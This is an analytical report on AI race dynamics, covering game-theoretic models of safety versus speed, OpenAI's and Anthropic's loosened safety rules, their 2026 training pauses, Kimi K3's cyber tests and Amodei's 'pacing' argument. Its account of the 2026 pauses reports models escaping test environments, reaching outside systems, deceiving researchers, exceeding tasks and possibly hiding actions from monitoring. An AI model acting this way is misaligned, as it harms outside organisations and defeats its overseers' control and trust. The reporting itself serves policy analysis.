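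More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Luck also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. In less decisive races, the knowledge makes the race safer, mainly because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

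The paper's historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the US government learned that the Soviet Union had only four, when the United States had 40. Better information might have prevented part of the American build-up. The cases only illustrate the model, because nobody can measure m for a past race.

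In converting compute into months, the Institute for Progress assumes that extra computing power brings predictable gains. If that is right, frontier AI is probably a fairly decisive race, so publishing exactly how close two rivals are could increase the risk.

### If safety does not cost speed

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a unit of safety costs a unit of speed. If it costs only k units, the score is c − ks, and the same reasoning gives

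s = min(1, Δ/(ke))

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, halving k, the speed lost to safety, doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4. At k = 0.2 the leader takes full precautions, and if safety doesn't slow development, there is no reason to cut it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also relies on the assumption that work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. In its model, each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so both reduce alignment work to the lowest level they can get away with. Some alignment work probably doesn't slow capability, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. Testing for dangerous abilities fits the assumption better, at least when it delays a release.

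Competition can raise safety if customers can tell which products are safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, and that an unsafe product can also bring lawsuits and regulation. They think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. The pressures are weaker in AI, since customers can't easily judge a model's safety and many of the people it could harm aren't customers.

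The chance of exposure matters a great deal here. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that others catch ignoring precautions gets nothing. Suppose a careless team is twice as fast as its careful rival. It gets two-thirds of the market if nobody finds out, compared with half if it had been careful. If p is the chance of exposure, carelessness pays when

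(1 − p) × 2/3 > 1/2, which means p < 25%

The figure would be higher if precautions also cost money. Independent testing could therefore make competition safer by exposing careless developers more often.

### When safety research raises the risk

Making a technology safer can also tempt rivals to use it too early. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where two states gradually learn about a technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

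With their values for a mild rivalry between two states that are level, making the most powerful version safer can raise the total risk. If that version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states choose the weaker version, and the total risk over the whole race is about 9%. If researchers lower the 22% to 19%, both states switch to the powerful version and the total risk rises to about 20%. Researchers would have to lower the chance of disaster per deployment to about 8% before the total risk fell below the original 9%.

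Safety research can backfire only if at least one state is holding back a more powerful version of its AI. If both states already deploy their most powerful versions, as bitter rivals are more likely to do, any safety improvement lowers the total risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between states that are only moderately hostile.

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't wait or choose a weaker system, so making safety easier always helps there. AI developers can delay a release or limit it to vetted customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest cyber models. Partial safeguards could lead them to release such models more widely, so making safety easier could increase risk in AI, though the formal model can't be used to estimate by how much.

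### A capable rival that is behind

In the original model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. Stafford and colleagues find that this isn't true in general. A state far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A state that is closer may gamble on a version of the technology it doesn't understand well if enmity is high. If it catches up, the risk can fall, because it can achieve the same performance more safely.

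The two models differ because in the first only the winner deploys a system, so a trailing team cannot cause a disaster. Chinese developers have been roughly half a year behind American ones and can deploy what they build, so their situation is closer to the second model.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that falling behind encourages risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical game in which two players act as AI companies. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps, but each unsafe move raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. In a similar game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. They also responded to what their opponents had just done. Players in these games risked only their own winnings, so the results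 may not apply to managers who could harm millions of people.

### If there is no finish line

A race for a single prize is a special case. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely, and that later companies can learn from the leader's work. In the original model, enmity (e) is low when second place is valuable, and with e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Investors were willing to cover Z.ai's losses while its models were about six months behind the frontier, which suggests that coming second in AI is worth something.

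Having many deployers creates a different problem, because safety then depends on the precautions of all of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If enmity is at its maximum and states don't know their own capabilities, giving both states equal influence over the risk can halve the level of safety they choose.

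*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g < 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

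If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). They will race if the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike, is lower than this. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down even when its rival never does, and pacing is the only equilibrium. Between these values, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

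Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.45 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If safety knowledge advances at g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is below both, so both firms race. If safety knowledge advances faster, at g = 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard is now above both, so the firms keep pace with safety knowledge. Safety research helps because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But if safety is already far behind, the leader may keep racing.

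Fudenberg and Koh also find, unlike *Racing to the Precipice*, that restraint is easier when firms can see each other's progress. In their model, a firm that sees a rival speed up can punish it by racing too. If progress is hidden, a firm can build a large lead before anyone responds. ChinaTalk claims that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, which would make cooperation harder. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* move only once and can't punish anyone, so they use information only to decide when to cut corners.

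Even without a finish line, competition encourages firms to move quickly, but it doesn't have to end in a race. Whether it does depends largely on how likely the firms think a disaster is, and they may well disagree about that.

### If a disaster does not harm everyone

Some failures mostly hurt the country or company responsible. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only developers that ignore precautions suffer setbacks. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful, but it doesn't remove the temptation to take risks to win. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold with private risks too, except that a state no longer has a reason to rush in order to prevent a rival's disaster. Their example is from the Second World War, when the American military moved quickly to more advanced aircraft and accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people.

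Countries may also differ in how much a disaster would harm them. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that minds a disaster less takes fewer precautions, and its more careful rival responds by cutting its own safety. They suggest that autocracies may be the less careful side, but this is an assumption in the model, and they offer no evidence that it holds for AI.

Shared harm also means that a developer without rivals could still be too careless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: developers care less about the distant future, some of the harm falls on other people, and they want to arrive first. Only the third comes from competition, so a company with no competitors would still need safety rules.

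### If countries are not single players

Many models include only two players, the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses such a model but acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. A two-player model leaves out the competition an American developer faces at home.

The original formula can be extended to several rivals. Each rival lets the leader win only if s ≤ Δ/e for its own gap and its own enmity, so the rival with the smallest Δ/e sets the leader's safety. Suppose an American developer leads another American company by 0.05 and a Chinese one by 0.2:

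| Enmity of the American rival | Enmity of the Chinese rival | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first case, ending the rivalry with China would not make the leader more careful, because the Chinese company has no effect on the leader's level of safety. In the second, national hostility determines how careful the leader is. With these leads, the Chinese rival matters only if its enmity is more than four times the American rival's. It is hard to say which case is closer to reality, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely for the same customers.

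A government could end the domestic race by merging its developers into one project. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. But a national project might make the foreign rival more hostile, which would lower safety again.

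Companies also consist of people with different aims. Askell and colleagues don't think companies are purely profit-seeking, but assume so to study something close to the worst case. Employees who object to a reckless release could make their company more careful than the models predict. Government pressure could make it less careful, as when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

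### When rivals can cooperate

Supporters of racing often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the rival more likely to race, so it may not be in a country's own interest. The models support this argument only when the danger is large enough. At moderate levels of risk, each side would slow down if it expected the other to, and the main obstacle is distrust.

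Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier:

- The developers trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer that cooperates alone loses little.
- A developer that cheats gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Governments can change some of these conditions. Inspections can build trust and reduce what a state can gain by cheating before others respond. An offer to share technology can increase the gains from cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can work without outside enforcement if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. American chip policy currently offers China no such exchange, and the conditions on H200 sales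 don't require Chinese developers to be more careful with what they build.

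## How competition has affected developers' safety practice

Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened some of their safety rules because of what less careful rivals might do. In 2026 both also interrupted work on new models after security incidents.

Developers face commercial pressure when they fear losing customers or investors to a competitor, and national pressure when they or their governments fear that another country will get ahead. A law that bound every American developer could relieve the commercial pressure among them, but not the pressure from China.

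### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Under this framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

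In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first do the following:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
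- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

The clause has a reasonable basis, because a strict filter at OpenAI prevents less harm if a hacker can get the same help from another company's model. But if every developer adopted such a clause, one developer's careless release could let all the others lower their standards to just above that developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism at the time.

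OpenAI didn't name a country or a company. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, so OpenAI may have written the clause with Chinese open-weight models in mind, but it applies equally to xAI or Meta. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, may be the kind of release the clause describes. OpenAI's next big change was toward more caution. In August it began rewriting the framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it added monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

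### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

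Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and a company without competitors would have had the same problem.

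National rivalry contributed indirectly to the other reasons. Anthropic complained that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, which left little prospect of rules that would bind all developers. President Trump summarised the government's view in September when he told reporters "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Rivalry with China can therefore weaken a company's safety rules even if the company worries only about its American competitors.

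Hostile states also make adequate safeguards more expensive. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights. The report's highest security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND thinks companies cannot yet meet that standard and will probably need help from the national security community to do so.

The new policy still promises delays for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, but only in some circumstances:

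| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors near that level have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

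Anthropic makes no promise to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the formal models predict the most danger. The first commitment resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic could rarely claim such a lead. The second commitment also covers Chinese developers if they will "soon" have a comparable model, but it is unclear whether half a year counts as soon.

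In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This is less useful to outsiders than a promise, because they can't tell in advance what would lead the company to pause. The new policy did add requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, for some models, let outside experts review the report.

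Anthropic probably did not drop the pledge in order to please the US government. In the same week, it refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its last limits on military use and surveillance, and lost its government business as a result.

### Shorter testing

The evidence on testing time is thinner. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was moving towards automated tests because it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A quick automated test may be enough for a small update, but it can't replace an experiment that takes months. Anthropic found that when such studies of biological risk ended, more powerful models were already available.

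Frequent releases make testing harder even if developers don't cut their testing budgets. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, OpenAI released five models, or about one every nine days. Most were cheaper or specialised versions that probably didn't each need a full set of new tests, but a slow test would have finished too late to inform most of the release decisions.

Anthropic's early experience shows why testing more often isn't always better. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which formally weakened the policy but may have improved the tests.

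Some lapses have no obvious connection to competition. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Haste or an ordinary oversight could have contributed.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both companies discovered that models they were testing had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Each responded by stopping some, but not all, of its work.

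| Developer | What it stopped or withheld | Duration | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and work on products |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Small-scale tests of behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, until about 31 August | New rules for outside testers |
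| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Releases of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

In August OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the models' abilities. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

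OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to reach the internet from a closed environment. The company cut off internet access for training and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found flaws OpenAI hadn't known about, and the company fixed them before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

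OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which it admits will slow its releases, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration for now.

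GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Customers don't want an assistant like that, so OpenAI had a commercial as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. The replacement came out between two and seven weeks after the original would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release the original.

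Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company also has an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and no plans to sell it. Withholding that model is weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, and it may have decided against a release because of cost or because it had a better model coming.

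### Which rivals made the pauses costly

OpenAI's two pauses in training totaled 25 days. Chinese developers were about six months behind, so even if OpenAI made no progress during the pauses, it would have lost about a seventh of its lead over them. American competitors were much closer. Anthropic released its new flagships on 9 November, and OpenAI followed eight days later.

The same comparison applies to OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses about 20% more compute, according to Constantin. If that applied to everything OpenAI runs, a given stock of chips would do the work of a stock 1.2 times smaller. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, the cost in time would be

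log₂(1.2) × 3.25 ≈ 0.85 months

or just under four weeks. This is a small part of the lead over China, but it matters in a contest where flagship releases are days apart. Both calculations suggest that commercial pressure gave OpenAI a stronger reason not to pause than national pressure did.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market listing and advertised it as beating Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

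Each company paused without waiting for the other to agree. But their incidents were similar and both stopped some work in August, so pausing put each at less of a competitive disadvantage. The pauses were also short, and both companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

### When rivals make each other more careful

Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Both companies may have had their own reasons for adopting them, but a company without a published framework looks worse once its main competitors have published theirs.

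A rival's disclosure of a failure can have a similar effect. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April 2026, and nobody at the company noticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure therefore probably improved safety at Anthropic, which would not have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet to protect its reputation.

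California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. These laws prevent a developer under competitive pressure from dropping its framework altogether, though they still allow it to choose weak thresholds.

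### Chinese developers

Chinese safety practice depends more on the state. In addition to the registration rules for public models, a national standard took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks to test for, most of which concern content, such as discrimination or threats to the political order.

CAISI found signs of these priorities in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On a set of test questions, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI counts this as censorship, though a Chinese regulator might see it as compliance. The difference between the two languages is hard to explain without some influence from Chinese rules or Chinese training data, although CAISI, as an American government body, has an obvious interest in testing for political bias in Chinese models.

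Voluntary commitments in China cover dangerous capabilities more directly. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for risks before release. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu had already joined Western developers in promising to publish a safety framework. At the end of 2025, the most detailed Chinese framework for frontier risks was from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and its partner Concordia AI. The leading Chinese companies had not published equivalents of the OpenAI and Anthropic policies.

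The best-known outside rating of developers' safety practices is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. A panel of experts grades each company on its published documents, its answers to a survey and other public evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also got a D.

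The index rewards disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. This probably lowers Chinese companies' scores most, since they report much of their testing to regulators instead of the public. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, criticized OpenAI's 2025 framework, so it is unlikely to grade any company generously. But neither bias explains why Meta and xAI scored no better than Z.ai. All the American companies face the same Chinese rivals, so national competition can't account for the differences among them.

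Chinese officials worry about AI risks. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of deepfakes, data leaks and cyberattacks, and named Claude and GPT as models that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Moonshot had recently published a Chinese model with some of the same abilities.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In the July 2026 tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks, reached step 11.

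The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it access.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting cyberattacks or developing tools to exploit software flaws. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test didn't directly compare the two. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 refused requests in the cyber tests of Mistral's Large 4, which suggests a real difference, at least with the strictest American models.

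Kimi K3 was therefore less capable than the American models but easier to misuse. A criminal who can't get past the filters on a stronger model may get more help from a weaker one that lacks working filters.

### Why published weights limit later safeguards

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts and close them. If it discovers a new danger after release, it can tighten the filters within hours or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

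The trained refusals are the only safeguards included in Kimi K3's weights. Callahan (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can do without Moonshot's filters. Cheap fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals too. Moonshot attached a custom licence to the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence gives the company grounds to sue a business that breaks its terms but does little to stop an anonymous hacker. A safer version released later would protect only the users who chose to install it.

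Developers of open-weight models have to do their safety work before release. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings only four days before Moonshot's deadline for Kimi K3, which left little time to act on them, and Moonshot released the weights anyway.

Chinese companies' reasons for releasing model weights openly were probably commercial at first, but national rivalry strengthened them, because American export controls leave these companies with few chips for serving customers abroad. The controls may slow Chinese developers while also encouraging them to release open-weight models, which are the hardest to make safe after release.

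### What the cases can show

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved in 2026 without rivals, so researchers have to infer the effect of competition from what companies say and from differences among companies. Companies' own explanations are useful, but a company that wants looser rules has reason to blame competitors rather than admit that it found the old rules inconvenient. Kaplan's remark is fairly good evidence that competition contributed to Anthropic's decision. It can't show that the company would otherwise have kept the pledge, especially since the thresholds would still have been ambiguous.

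The pauses show that developers will stop some work when their models attack outsiders, even with competitors close behind, but competition may still have made the pauses shorter. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Training had resumed three weeks before the report, though a less hurried company might have waited for the fixes to be verified.

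Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because competition and capability grew together. Models in 2023 couldn't break out of a test environment, so they gave developers no reason to pause. The stronger measures of 2026 may reflect greater danger, pressure from Congress or a real change of attitude. The companies might have adopted them earlier if they had faced less competition.

The public record also leaves out many cases, because the press reports pauses but usually not quietly skipped tests. Anthropic itself didn't know about its incidents for months, so outsiders have probably seen only part of how competition affects everyday safety work.

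The export rule of November 2026 may offer a better test of how national competition affects safety practice. If it leaves Chinese developers further behind in 2027, American companies will face less competition from China but no less from each other. If they then test their models for longer and release them more slowly, that would suggest that competition with China had been holding safety back. If they keep the same pace, competition among themselves is the more likely reason for it.

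## Whether a national lead makes it possible to slow down

The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 reduced the American lead over China only a little. A year-long slowdown would reduce it much more, and people who oppose one usually give China as the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to this objection that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, so they should widen their lead and then use it to work on safety.

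### Amodei's argument

By "pacing," Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, not that they should stop training. He thinks pacing has become urgent because companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. He also points to the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI agents. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

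He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently on their own. Researchers can learn far more about these dangers from current models.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He argues that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could give China military dominance over democracies. He therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

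| Step in the argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Capability is outrunning safety, so developers need more time | Developers would use the time for safety, and the problems can be solved with more time |
| A Chinese lead would be very dangerous | A lead in models brings military power, and Beijing would use it against others |
| Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead | China keeps its own pace whatever American developers do |
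| They should make the lead as large as possible | Export controls and similar measures work, and China doesn't respond dangerously |
| They should spend the lead on safety | Governments and companies will at some point consider the lead large enough to spend |

To widen the lead, Amodei would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets, and act against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants talks with Beijing but doesn't want to give up the export controls to get them.

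### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose American developers lead by L months and slow to a fraction r of their former speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so China draws level after

t = L / (1 − r)

If American developers have a six-month lead, slowing to half speed uses it up in 12 months, and slowing to 80% of full speed uses it up in 30 months. In both cases they end up six months behind where they would have been, but the gentler slowdown spreads that delay over a longer period.

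Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his figures, American companies could slow down by at most a year before losing their lead, so the plan works only if the lead grows or China slows down too.

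China might slow down without agreeing to. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When the American frontier moves more slowly, they have less to learn from. If their speed falls to a fraction s that is still above r, the delay American developers can afford becomes

L(1 − r) / (s − r)

If American AI progress slowed to half speed and Chinese progress slowed to 75%, a six-month American lead would allow 12 months of delay. The 75% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much Chinese progress would slow.

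How much of its lead a country would lose also depends on what developers slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute, or on the use of AI in AI research, to use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. At the Institute for Progress's rate, halving the compute for training would reduce the lead by just over three months. Holding finished models back for longer would reduce it less, because if American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new models to distil. But delaying releases wouldn't slow the growth of capability inside companies, and the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

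Parrack also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, but he measures that lead in chips. He estimates that a leading American developer, with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, can do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The American developer could therefore match its rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as its rival for research, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% of its compute left for safety and security.

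The advantage in running finished models is larger. China has one unit of compute for every nine in the United States. If each country spent half a unit on research, the United States would have

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

times as much left to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. If Beijing merged four equal developers, the combined project would have slightly more compute than the leading American one. His argument also fails if China can steal the best American model, because theft can close a research gap overnight. He considers the risk of theft a reason to slow down, since companies need time to secure their weights. He adds that a steadier pace may reduce overall speed only a little, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI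 by weeks to months.

### How large a lead would be enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian met several people who said that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, it will never use its lead to slow down.

Qian disputes six perceptions that sustain the fear of China despite its measured lag in AI. Three are about what goes into AI, and three are about how people use it.

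One argument is that China's pool of talent will put it ahead, helped by researchers who return from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But the researchers in the 2019 group had already moved by then, so their choices are weak evidence about younger researchers, far fewer of whom now come to the United States.

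China's electricity supply is another worry, but Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. She also notes that China has less electricity per person. This is a weak argument, because a data centre depends on the power available at its site, not on the national average. The shortage of chips is enough to support her case.

China's surveillance system is unlikely to give it the advantage in training data that people expect. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, so developers in both countries pre-train mostly on the same Western internet. Pre-training also matters less than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training accounted for about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026. Post-training requires specialised data, which surveillance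 records don't readily supply.

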